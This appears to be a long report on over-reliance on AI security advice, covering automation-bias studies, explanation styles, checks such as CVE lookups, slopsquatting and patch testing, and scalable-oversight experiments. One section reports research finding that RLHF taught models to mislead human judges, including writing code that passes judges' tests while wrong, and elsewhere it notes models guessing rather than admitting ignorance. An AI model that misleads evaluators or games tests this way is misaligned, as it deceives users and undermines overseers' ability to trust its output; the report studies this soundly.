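In the intrusion task, people and the model together found more attacks than either did alone. This was better than in Bono's trial, where analysts did worse with the agent than the agent would have done by itself. One likely reason is that the CSIRO study used weak models, so people had more to add. The phishing group used Llama 2, a small model from 2023, and the intrusion group used GPT-4. The intrusion group also always worked alone first, so some of its improvement may have come from practice.

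Participants replaced a wrong answer with the model's right one in 28 cases, and a right answer with the model's wrong one in eight. But they had many more chances to benefit from good advice than to be misled by bad advice. In the intrusion task, only 13% of the model's answers were wrong, probably six or seven in all, and in five of those cases a participant who had been right switched to the model's answer.

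Each person judged only six emails or four traffic records, so these percentages are imprecise. The study still shows how a better average can hide a serious weakness, because someone who accepts every verdict from a mostly correct model will improve a lot while catching none of its errors.

*LLMs in Cybersecurity* (Pekaric, Zech and Mattson, 2025) has a more pessimistic reputation but offers weaker evidence. In the study, 21 master's students with security backgrounds did security tasks. Eleven worked unaided, and ten could use any language model they liked. The students with a model did better on easy and medium tasks. For one legitimate email, 88% of them recognized it as legitimate, compared with 18% of the unaided students.

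On the hardest tasks, some students who could use a model made mistakes. Several chose the wrong defence in the final question, and others recommended redundancy (keeping spare systems ready) against attacks where spares offer little protection. Pekaric and colleagues connect these mistakes to automation bias, but they planted no errors and don't report what the models had advised. Some students chose to answer without the model, so those who made mistakes may have followed bad advice, ignored good advice or not asked at all.

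The paper also reports that psychologically resilient people benefited more from the models, with a correlation of 0.86 between resilience and accuracy in the group that had them. That group had only ten people, and their resilience scores hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.88 on a scale from 6 to 30. The correlation is therefore a weak basis for deciding who can safely use a model. Hilti, a construction tool maker with no obvious stake in the answer, funded the work.

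### Whether experts rely on the machine less

Many of the people Thurner and colleagues interviewed thought that expertise protects against over-reliance on models. They described junior analysts as more trusting than senior ones, and some argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors. If so, analysts with less expertise, whom models help most, are also the least able to notice those errors.

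The best comparison between trained and untrained people comes from a study of aircraft identification, not computer security. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's. The members of the public came from nine countries, were similar in age to the cadets and had also attended university. Participants answered, received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

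The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. For trials with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 8% for the cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task. Both rates are far below the 46% in Microsoft's trial, perhaps partly because the cadets and the public had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice.

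Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this is only weak evidence that the cadets achieved their result without distrusting the AI in general. The 45% probably includes many people who didn't switch because their first answer was already right, since the number of trials matches all the easier rounds with AI advice, not just those where the advice contradicted the first answer.

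What protected the cadets is also unclear. They identified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice, while the public identified 52%, barely better than guessing. But after Kahn and colleagues controlled for the other differences, skill at the practice task didn't predict who followed wrong advice. The cadets also knew more about AI and had military training, and they took the test in 2025, when chatbots had become familiar, while the public took it in 2022. The study can't separate these remaining explanations.

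Research from other fields suggests that familiarity with the task matters as much as training. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) count nine studies that found automation bias, though they list one of them twice, and four that did not. In all four studies that found no bias, experts did tasks from their own jobs. When experts did show bias on such tasks, it was much weaker than in the other studies.

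Many of the studies that found strong automation bias used online workers who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answers. They may have agreed with the machine to save time, and experts given a dull task outside their job might do the same. An office manager whose patients' records are at risk has a better reason to be careful than workers paid a few cents per answer, and may be less prone to the bias than they were. But motivation doesn't help much if the manager can't recognize a suspicious email header.

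Bono's results cast some doubt on the idea that experts doing their own work are safe from wrong verdicts. The analysts were professionals doing an ordinary part of their job, and accuracy affected their pay, yet seeing a false "harmless" verdict nearly tripled their miss rate. However, speed also affected their pay and the emails came from another company, so the setting wasn't quite their own.

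Years of experience may not help much either. In Bono's trial, analysts with less than a year's experience found more of the malicious emails than their seniors did, by eight or nine percentage points. Bono suggests this is because junior analysts spend more of their day on reported emails. That would fit the experiments by Braz and colleagues, where years of experience didn't predict who found the planted flaws. The trial report doesn't break down results on the planted errors by experience, so it doesn't show whether juniors were also better at resisting wrong verdicts. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathologists' work, describes the research on inexperience as inconclusive and the research on time pressure as mixed.

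People can also catch some wrong verdicts without security expertise. A manager told Thurner and colleagues about a model that kept flagging large encrypted transfers at night as possible data theft, when they were the company's scheduled backups. The office manager of a dental clinic would recognize the clinic's own backups just as quickly, and might know that a supplier really did change its bank details last week. But this knowledge mostly helps people dismiss false alarms. To catch a false "harmless" verdict, the office manager would have to look at an email or a login that the model hadn't flagged.

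## How wording, confidence and explanations affect the reader

An office manager who can't judge a suspicious login can still look at how well the model's answer reads, how long it is, how sure it sounds and what reasons it gives. These cues help only if they are more common in right answers than in wrong ones. In the experiments so far, longer answers have made readers more confident without helping them spot errors, and writing quality has been a poor guide to accuracy. Stated confidence can help, but only if the model's uncertainty appears in its answer.

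### How well readers tell right answers from wrong ones

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people how likely a model's answers were to be right. The questions were either trivia or multiple choice in subjects where most participants had no expertise. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, which are all old models now.

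The researchers measured how often people rated a right answer higher than a wrong one. People who read the models' ordinary explanations did so in 59–60% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The probability a model assigns to its own answer, which users normally don't see, was a more reliable guide. It was higher for the right answer in 75–78% of pairs.

To see what 59% means in practice, suppose that readers' confidence in right answers and in wrong ones follows two bell curves of equal width. A reader who rejects the least convincing fifth of the right answers will then reject about 30% of the wrong ones. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, that reader rejects 15 wrong answers and 190 right ones. A reader who could see the model's own probability would reject about 27 wrong answers while also rejecting 190 right ones.

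The researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about, so the models were right only 50–63% of the time. A current model makes fewer errors on ordinary questions, and those errors may be easier or harder for readers to spot.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Long ones typically had 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest answers gave no reasons, only a line such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than none. But they ranked right answers above wrong ones in only 54% of pairs with long explanations, compared with 57% with no reasons, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So a long explanation of why a server is safe deserves no extra trust for its length.

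### What stated confidence is worth

Readers responded strongly to wording such as "I am not sure", so stated confidence is a useful cue if it matches the probability the model assigns to its answer. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings of answers whose wording happened to fit that probability. In those cases, people were noticeably better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

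However, the participants' own answers to the questions did not improve, because knowing that an answer is doubtful isn't enough to work out the right one. Unlike the participants, an operator who doubts an answer can phone somebody who knows.

But many leading models guess instead of admitting that they don't know. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, asks them factual questions on a broad range of topics. Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the company calculates the share that the model answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. The figures below come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

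| Model | Guessed when it did not know |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

These rates count only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so the share of all questions it got wrong is lower. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of all the questions correctly and guessed on 11% of the rest, so it gave wrong answers to only about five in 100 questions. Gemini 4 Argon knew less, with 48% correct, but got only about two in 100 wrong. If Argon answers a question at all, that is good evidence that the answer is right. Greater knowledge doesn't guarantee less guessing, since GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy of any model on the test.

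The questions were not specifically about security, and the published rates don't show how sure the guesses sounded. Better calibration also wouldn't help readers catch every error that matters to a small organization. For example, the model that gave the dental clinic its all-clear had interpreted the firewall rules correctly, so high confidence was justified.

### Readable text with wrong facts

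Good writing is an even weaker sign of accuracy. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google study involving 18 of the company's security analysts and 50 real incidents, such as phishing attacks and malware infections. Gemini 1.5 Flash, an inexpensive model from 2024, summarized each incident from the investigators' notes. Analysts then compared its summary with the one a colleague had written at the time.

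Evaluators preferred the human-written summary in 61% of 211 comparisons. They reported factual errors in the model's summary in 42% of comparisons and missing details in 35%, but complained about its readability in only 2%. In 14%, they praised it as more readable than the human-written one.

One summary implied that malware had been blocked before it ran, although its first stage had run. Another said that a project's owner was working to improve security, which the notes did not mention. A manager who read only the summary would have no reason to doubt either sentence. The analysts noticed because they had the full record, and 12 of the 18 had more than ten years' experience.

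Checking was hard work even for them. They edited 75 of the model's drafts and corrected at least one factual error in 59% of them. Editing a draft took 250 seconds on average, compared with 310 for writing from scratch, but the difference could be due to chance. One analyst said that fixing a draft with invented details took longer than writing a new summary would have.

Two other analysts preferred the edited drafts to the original human summaries in 77% of comparisons and preferred the originals in 11%. The edited drafts were also about 30% longer, which may have made them more complete or just more impressive. The comparison did not measure how many errors remained after editing.

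An explanation can also describe the code correctly and still mislead. *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Johnson, Fomina and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o's explanations of warnings from a program that scans code for flaws. Four security trainers rated the accuracy of 90% of the explanations as good or very good, where accuracy meant that the explanation matched the warning and the code. But the researchers noticed that GPT-4o explained false alarms as if they were real.

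GPT-4o had been prompted to explain "the vulnerability detected", not to check whether there was one. An operator who pastes in a scanner's warning and asks what it means makes the same request. Asking GPT-4o whether the code was vulnerable might not have helped much. In a separate test, 41% of the code samples it called vulnerable were safe, compared with 22% for the newer GPT-5.

### When an explanation makes checking easier

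In many experiments, people followed wrong AI advice at least as often with an explanation as without one, even though a bad reason can reveal a wrong answer. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that the explanations in those experiments took about as much effort to check as the task itself. People weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, and often accept the answer unchecked. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task.

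In five studies, 731 people had to work out which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's suggested path highlighted, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong. The highlighting made no difference on small and medium mazes, but on the largest, which were hard to solve alone, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong suggestions. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when explanations were easier to follow or when correct answers paid more.

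As a rough example, suppose 2% of a model's answers are wrong, acting on a wrong one costs $10,000, and checking catches 80% of the errors. Checking an answer is then worth up to 0.02 × 0.8 × $10,000 = $160 of the operator's time. But if operators can't judge the model's reasons, they are as likely to reject a right answer as a wrong one, so checking is worth nothing no matter how much a wrong answer costs.

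Anyone can see whether a line crosses a wall, but security explanations are often harder to check. Suppose the model tells the clinic's manager that the patient records are safe because the database accepts connections on only one port and the firewall blocks that port. A manager who doesn't know what a port is would have to learn nearly enough to do the whole assessment before checking either step. The explanation doesn't make the answer any easier for the manager to check, but it may well make it more convincing.

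An explanation for an all-clear can also be incomplete, because it can cover only the paths the model analyzed. Every step in the firewall explanation could be true while the database remains open through the server's second address, so even a reader who could check every step would find nothing wrong.

An explanation is more useful when it directs the operator to something they can see. After the break-in to the receptionist's email, the model could have explained that intruders often forward copies of messages to themselves, so the mailbox's forwarding settings should be empty. The manager could have checked those settings in a minute.

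### Explanation styles for security alerts

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four ways of explaining an AI's recommendation on a security alert. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security each used all four. Three of them were a bar showing the AI's confidence, two or three sentences of reasons, and a confidence bar that people could expand to read the reasons. The fourth was a "what if" statement, for example that the alert would matter less if the sender's address were not on a list of known threats.

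The paper's results table has no column headings, but the statistical tests imply this order:

| Explanation | Alerts judged correctly | Average time | Changed their first judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 12% |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 18% |
| "What if" statement | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 19% |
| Confidence bar with optional reasons | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 23% |

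People were fastest with written reasons, and Rajhans reports that novices tended to trust these too much. The "what if" statements led to better judgements but took the most time and mental effort. This fits the idea that people catch more errors when the display gives them something to test.

The evidence is thin, though. Each person judged only four alerts in each style, and the paper doesn't report how often the AI was wrong or what people did when it was. People may have scored higher because they followed good advice more often, not because they rejected bad advice. Bono's phishing trial has a similar gap because it showed no verdicts without an explanation.

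Rajhans' "trust calibration" score comes from a questionnaire about trust in automation, so a higher score may just mean more trust. The paper also found that novices over-trusted written reasons, yet it recommends them as the main explanation style for junior analysts.

### Training on human approval

Developers may also unintentionally train models to produce whatever convinces readers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a scoring model learns to predict the ratings, and the original model learns to write answers that score well. If raters give high ratings to wrong answers that look right, the training will reward those too.

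Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this with two small models, one that answered questions about long stories and one that wrote programs. They hired 35 people to judge the story answers within three minutes each, and ten students to judge the programs within ten minutes. The story model went through two versions of the training, one with a scoring model built for that task and one with a general scoring model. The training barely improved the share of correct answers, but people accepted many more of the wrong ones:

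| Task | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific scoring | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general scoring | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and tried slightly more tests. But those programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass all of the three to five tests a judge had written. The training had rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which were much like the tests the judges thought of.

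In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with the training. Wen and colleagues' code had cut the stories so short that in about 86–88% of cases the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The scoring model was not given any of the story. As a result, the training could teach almost nothing except how to sound right.

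When Chandna and colleagues repeated the general-scoring version with full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the experiment with human judges or rerun the programming task, where the code had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

Wen and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that people accept persuasive wrong answers, but poor evidence that ordinary training makes models this misleading. The faulty set-up does resemble training on user feedback, because an operator who gives a security answer a thumbs-up may have as little information about whether it is right as the scoring model had about the stories. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on such feedback has already made some released models misleading.

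Later work supports the general concern. According to *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction score to more than 80%, but also made empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language more common. People's approval can itself be a weak signal. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), Wu had people choose between texts, then secretly swapped their choices. The participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps.

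### Deciding before seeing the advice

Making people decide, or at least wait and think, before they see an AI's advice or its reasons can make them less likely to follow correct advice as well as wrong advice. In an earlier study that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe, measures of this kind had both effects, and overall people did not do significantly better than those without an AI. They performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so an organization that adopts such a rule can expect complaints.

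Doing the work first can also expose gaps that people would miss if they started from a ready-made answer. One Google analyst valued writing summaries by hand because it forced them to confirm that they had followed every lead and that everything made sense.

People without expertise who reject a model's answer may replace it with a worse one. In Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, participants gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. The model was right on about half of the questions overall, so participants tended to disagree with it where it was weaker. Their doubts were somewhat informative, even though their own answers didn't improve on the model's. An operator in that position would do better to raise the doubt with someone else than to act on their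 own answer.

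## Checks an organization can run without security judgement

A lookup or a command can settle some doubts about a model's security advice, so those doubts don't need a second opinion. A competent administrator or developer can run these checks without knowing whether the model's reasoning is right.

### The clinic's web server

Suppose the news reports a flaw in Apache, the program that serves the dental clinic's website. The office manager pastes the server's configuration into a model and asks whether the clinic is affected. The model answers that it isn't, because the flaw is in Apache's proxy module, an optional component that passes visitors' requests to other programs, and the clinic has that module disabled.

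A technician who works for the clinic a few hours a month can check most of this. The technician uses the CVE number to find Apache's advisory, which confirms that the flaw exists and is in the proxy module. The server runs Ubuntu, a version of Linux, so the technician then compares the exact version of the installed package with Ubuntu's page for the flaw. Apache's version number isn't enough, because Ubuntu often repairs a flaw without changing that number. The installed package is affected, so whether the answer is right depends only on the proxy module.

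`apache2ctl -M` lists the modules, and the proxy module isn't among them. The command reads the configuration files on disk, so it would give the same list if somebody had disabled the module this morning and not yet restarted the server. The technician restarts the server to be sure the module isn't loaded.

After perhaps half an hour, the technician has confirmed everything the model said. But "not affected" also includes a claim of absence, that no other route reaches the flaw, and the model never mentioned other routes. Another module might call the same faulty code, or the clinic's X-ray software might have installed its own copy of Apache with the proxy module on. The technician can look for a second copy by listing the programs that accept connections, and can rule out other routes one at a time, but no command lists the routes nobody has thought of.

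If Ubuntu has released an update, the technician can avoid the question by installing it. The update repairs the code in that copy of Apache, so it no longer matters whether the module is on. The clinic still has to trust Ubuntu's repair, but it no longer depends on the model's reasoning.

The table covers the update and five other checks. The times are rough estimates for somebody who has done similar work before.

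| Check | What goes in | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open | Skill and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the flaw and affected versions | CVE number, exact package version, supplier's advisory | The supplier does or doesn't list this version as affected | Errors in the advisory, other copies, how exposed the system is | Administrator, 10–30 minutes |
| Confirm that a package, setting or function exists | Its exact name, the official registry or manual | The name is real | Whether it is safe and does what the model says | Administrator or developer, a few minutes |
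| Run the proof of concept before and after the fix | A working script, a test copy, the patch | This attack worked before and now fails | Other inputs and other routes | Administrator, an hour to a day |
| Run the project's tests | The patched code, existing tests | Whatever the tests cover still works | Everything they don't cover, often including security | Developer, minutes if the tests exist |
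| Fuzz the program | A test harness, sample inputs, computing time | No failure appeared in the time allowed | Code the fuzzer didn't reach, flaws that cause no crash | Experienced developer, hours to days to set up |
| Install the supplier's update | The official package, a backup | The machine has the version the supplier calls fixed | Mistakes in the fix, other copies, earlier break-ins | Administrator, under an hour |

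### Looking up the flaw

Lookups matter most for new flaws. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026), a guide co-published by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), describes models as "frozen in time". A model has no information about a flaw announced after its training unless it searches for it or the user supplies the details. It may even recommend an old, vulnerable version of a component as the secure choice.

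Nobody can look up every new vulnerability by hand. According to Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide for volunteer maintainers, the CVE program published 88,601 vulnerabilities in 2026 up to October 29, or about 290 a day. That is more than twice as many as in the same period of 2025. GitHub's *Best practices for maintaining dependencies* recommends scheduled scans that check a project's components against known vulnerabilities, and automatic proposals for critical updates. This suits a software project that keeps a list of its components, but a clinic that buys its software usually has no such list and depends on notices from its suppliers.

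The people who assess flaws in open-source software and write the fixes are mostly unpaid, and 2026 has been a busy year for them, so the first version of an advisory may well give the wrong range of affected versions. If the clinic appears safe on the first lookup, it makes sense to check again a few days later.

A correct lookup still doesn't show how much a flaw matters to a particular organization. Aniszczyk and colleagues point out that neither outsiders nor models know how an organization has set up its software, or what data is stored next to it. The operator is better placed to know this. The office manager may not understand the advisory, but knows that the booking site and the patient records are on the same machine.

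### Invented package names

Programmers build software largely from packages, which are ready-made components that anyone can download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker who notices this can publish a package under the invented name and wait for people to install it. This is called slopsquatting. *Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) traces the name to a conversation in April 2025.

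Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, then checked every package name against the live registries. The share of package mentions that named a nonexistent package ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. Depending on the model, 2.2–3.4% of answers contained at least one invented name.

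Commercial models were about as good in 2024, when they averaged 5.2% in an earlier study with the same questions. The open-weight models in that study averaged 21.7%, while DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model in Churilov's test, had a rate of 4.8%. None of the five models in Churilov's test could search the web. *Slopsquatting*, research from the security vendor TrendAI, reports that coding agents that reason step by step and search the web have roughly half the rate of models alone.

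Looking up a package name doesn't protect against an attacker who has registered it, because the lookup finds the attacker's package and the name passes the check. PyPI and npm don't review first-time uploads. If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails and does no harm, even without the lookup.

So far this seems to be rare. Of 2,282 names the models had invented, 25 had an owner about six months later. At least one of those packages contained malware, and two were empty. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of the other 22, and some may belong to researchers who reserved the names to stop attackers from taking them. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

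All five models invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach customers of several AI companies at once. The registries block some of the names. More than half differ from a real package's name by one character, which makes them easy to misread as the real one.

The better check is whether the package is the one the developer needs. The developer can copy the installation command from the project's official website instead of from the model. A package that was first published last month and has hardly any downloads is suspicious, even if its description sounds right.

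A lookup can also reject a correct answer. A Python program that reads YAML files contains the line `import yaml`, but the package is called PyYAML. In earlier versions of the study, Churilov made this kind of mistake and counted 26 correct names among those that all the models had supposedly invented. An operator checking names by hand could easily make the same mistake.

Settings also need checking. Apache refuses to start if its configuration contains a setting it doesn't recognize, and running `apache2ctl configtest` reveals the problem in advance. Many other programs ignore unknown settings, so if a model invents one called something like "block_external_access", the program will start normally without blocking anything.

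### Running the attack before and after the fix

To test a patch, the technician first runs the proof-of-concept script on an unpatched test copy. The script has to work there, since otherwise its failure after patching isn't evidence that the patch works. The technician then applies the patch, changes nothing else and runs the script again. Once the test copy exists, someone who can't read code can follow these steps. The copy should have no connection to the clinic's network, because a script from the internet can contain malware.

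Meta's *AutoPatchBench* (2025) gives the example of a program that copies text into a space that holds eight characters, so longer text overflows and can crash it. The patch copies only the first seven characters and adds an end marker. The article describes confirming the patch by rerunning the input that caused the crash, and mentions further checks for side effects.

The rerun shows that this crash is gone, but the patched program also shortens "Alexandra" to "Alexand". That is harmless if the program only prints a greeting, but could be serious if it uses the name to find a patient's file. The rerun wouldn't reveal this error, because it doesn't cause a crash. It also wouldn't reveal another route to the flaw, which is why the agents in PatchBench stopped crashes far more often than they repaired the underlying flaws.

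### Tests and fuzzing

A project's own tests can catch the shortened name only if one of them uses a name longer than seven letters. Running the tests usually takes one command. The developer should also run them before applying the patch, since some may already fail for other reasons.

OpenSSF (2026) recommends turning every fixed vulnerability into a permanent test, so that the flaw can't return unnoticed. Aniszczyk and colleagues also ask people who report flaws to include test cases, which gives a small project some tests it didn't have to write.

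Models can write tests too. OpenAI's *Fix and verify security findings* describes a tool that confirms a flaw, writes a patch, adds tests and checks that legitimate uses still work. But the agent's tests may be based on the same misunderstanding as its patch. An agent that thought mruby's flaw was in the virtual machine would probably have tested the virtual machine. The operator should at least run the tests and look at the results, instead of relying on the agent's statement that they passed.

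Fuzzing covers inputs that nobody thought to test, but it takes more skill because a developer has to write a harness, a small program that feeds altered inputs to one part of the software. Google (2024) breaks this into drafting the harness, getting it to compile, and running it to find and fix its obvious mistakes. *AI and the Software Vulnerability Lifecycle*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes how AI agents can now write harnesses, collect sample inputs, run the fuzzer and interpret the results.

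That makes fuzzing easier to start, but somebody still has to handle the bugs it finds. OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for open-source projects, has found tens of thousands of bugs since 2016. Kilian and Ingram (2026) acknowledge in *From Finding to Fixing* that this increases the burden on maintainers, who have to keep the harnesses working and write the fixes.

Fuzzing also works best on flaws that make a program fail visibly. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a booking site that shows one patient another patient's appointment keeps running normally. Unless somebody has given the fuzzer a rule about who may see which appointment, a week without a crash is almost no evidence that the site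 keeps appointments private.

The clinic has no reason to fuzz Apache, because Apache's developers and outside researchers can do that far better. Fuzzing makes sense for a volunteer project that maintains a file reader or a network library, since strangers can send those programs any input they like.

### Why the supplier's update is usually better

Installing Ubuntu's update is almost always better than having a model write a patch for the clinic's copy of Apache. People who know the software have reviewed the update, and many other organizations will run it and complain if it breaks something.

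A private patch also needs maintenance. OpenSSF's *New Guide on Simplifying Software Component Updates* advises users not to modify components themselves, because they have to adapt their changes to each new version. The clinic's next routine update of Apache would probably overwrite the patch. If that update didn't fix the same flaw, the server would become vulnerable again without anyone noticing.

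Suppliers make mistakes too. Linux's maintainers got their first fix for Copy Fail wrong, but they corrected it, and everyone who installs updates regularly gets the correction. If the clinic wrote its own patch and made a mistake, nobody would send it a correction. Regular updates also make urgent ones easier. OpenSSF's *Concise Guide for Developing More Secure Software* warns that if a project lets its components fall behind, they become hard to update to fix a vulnerability.

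Sometimes there is no update yet. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) cites a figure from the security company Mandiant that puts the average time from patch to exploitation at minus seven days, meaning that attackers often start using a flaw about a week before its patch exists. The average can include only flaws that somebody exploited, so it doesn't show that most new flaws are already under attack. Still, the clinic may need to act before Ubuntu has an update.

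Disabling the proxy module that week is a sensible precaution, even if nobody can prove that it blocks every way of exploiting the flaw. Installing the update later won't remove an intruder who got in earlier, so if attackers were already using the flaw, the clinic also needs somebody to look for signs of a break-in.

### What OpenSSF and Anthropic recommend

OpenSSF advises always requiring both automated tests and review by another person before accepting a patch from an AI. It also recommends finding possible vulnerabilities and confirming them in separate steps, because an agent that does both at once often comes up with reasons to dismiss real ones.

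In the guide, Wheeler writes that many vulnerabilities are relatively easy to fix, with changes to only one line or a few neighboring ones. Models can be especially good at fixing these once someone tells them what to fix. But it can be hard to tell in advance which flaws are easy to fix, as the mruby crash showed.

Anthropic observes that people can now generate patches faster than they can verify them. It therefore advises 1Password to verify patches by running and attacking the software, but to leave the final decision to experts. Anthropic recommends expert review "at current model capabilities", so the advice may change as models improve.

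Running the software suits operators better than reading a patch, but an expert still has to decide which attacks to run. The fragile patches in the study by Mierczuk and colleagues had already passed their tests, so rerunning the same tests would not have shown that they were fragile.

The main obstacle is therefore the cost of an expert's time, which limits how many patches a volunteer project can have reliably judged, even if it can afford to generate plenty. In 1Password's study, an attempt to write and automatically validate one patch cost $2.11 with ChatGPT 5.5 and $2.81 with Claude Opus 4.8. Those figures exclude the cost of confirming that the patch fully fixes the vulnerability and preserves the software's behavior. For comparison, Aniszczyk and colleagues estimate that a developer needs one to eight hours to evaluate a single vulnerability report. At an assumed $50 an hour, that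 is $50 to $400.

### When there is nothing to test with

Most small organizations probably don't have the test copy, tests and proof of concept that these checks need, since few employ any IT staff. There don't seem to be good figures on this. A clinic that bought its booking software, for example, doesn't have the developer's tests.

The technician checked the flaw, the version and the module without a test copy, and can also install Ubuntu's update without one after making a backup. If the clinic's provider can restore a backup to a rented machine, that machine can serve as a test copy for a day. It will contain real patient records, so it needs the same protection as the original, and the technician should delete it afterwards.

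Open-source projects have more options and may not need a permanent test environment. *OpenAnt* (2026) presents a tool that uses a model to look for vulnerabilities, builds a temporary environment for each attack, runs the attack there in isolation and then discards the environment. Its evaluation covered widely used software such as OpenSSL and WordPress. But a tool that works from public code is unlikely to reproduce a clinic's server with its old settings and X-ray software, and the dangerous detail may be in one of those.

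Some projects get the missing tests from outsiders. In Patch the Planet, engineers from Trail of Bits add tests and fuzzing harnesses as well as fixes. Their work covered 19 projects in the first week, and more than 30 have joined. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. These programs show that outsiders can do the preparation, but they reach only a tiny share of open-source projects and no clinics.

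A missing proof of concept is harder to replace. Aniszczyk and colleagues urge researchers to keep proofs of concept private until a fix is available, because attackers can use them too. That policy is right, but it leaves the clinic without one during the days when it most wants to test its server. The best models can write one, but a failed script is only weak evidence that the server is safe.

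In the worst case, with no update and no way to test, the technician can disable the module, restart the server and still not know whether the clinic is safe. The manager can then take the website offline until the update arrives and have patients book by phone. The manager can make that decision without understanding the flaw, as long as they know what the clinic would lose from a few days without online booking.

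## Using other models to check the answer

Before taking the website offline, the manager could paste the first model's answer into another model and ask what is wrong with it. This takes a minute, costs almost nothing and doesn't require a test copy. But the manager would then have to judge the second model's answer too, and may be no better at judging that one.

Scalable oversight is the study of how a judge can supervise a system that knows more than the judge does. Most researchers in the field are thinking of future AI systems that outperform every human expert, but an office manager who doesn't know what a network port is has the same problem with a chatbot today.

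### Sandwiching

The experimental design closest to the clinic's case is called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than most people but worse than experts. Non-experts work with the model in any way they like until they have answers they trust, but they can't ask an expert or read what experts have written. Experts then grade the answers.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version of this in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions with known answers in place of the experts. Some questions came from specialized exams. Others were about short stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but people had only five minutes. They could chat with an assistant that often made mistakes.

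| Correct answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best result | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The results for each task come from only four people, because the researchers excluded a fifth person who had outscored the model without its help. The participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. They found it helped to ask about each option in a fresh conversation, or to ask for a quotation from the story and look it up. Even so, when the group's pooled confidence in an exam answer reached the maximum of 99%, the answer was right only 81% of the time.

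*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and found that people were less likely to get an exam question right if they exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. Hard questions may have led to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits people who answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers to the rest. That strategy works as long as people know things the model doesn't, which becomes rarer as models improve.

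The same researchers then ran two experiments of their own, on contract law, evidence law, medicine or surgery, and the invented language Lojban. In the first, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, whose answers were right on three of them. People scored 55% before the conversation and 71% after. They would have scored 75% by copying the model's answers.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made no significant difference overall, but this group did better on the questions the model got wrong. Some people also caught errors by questioning the model until it contradicted itself.

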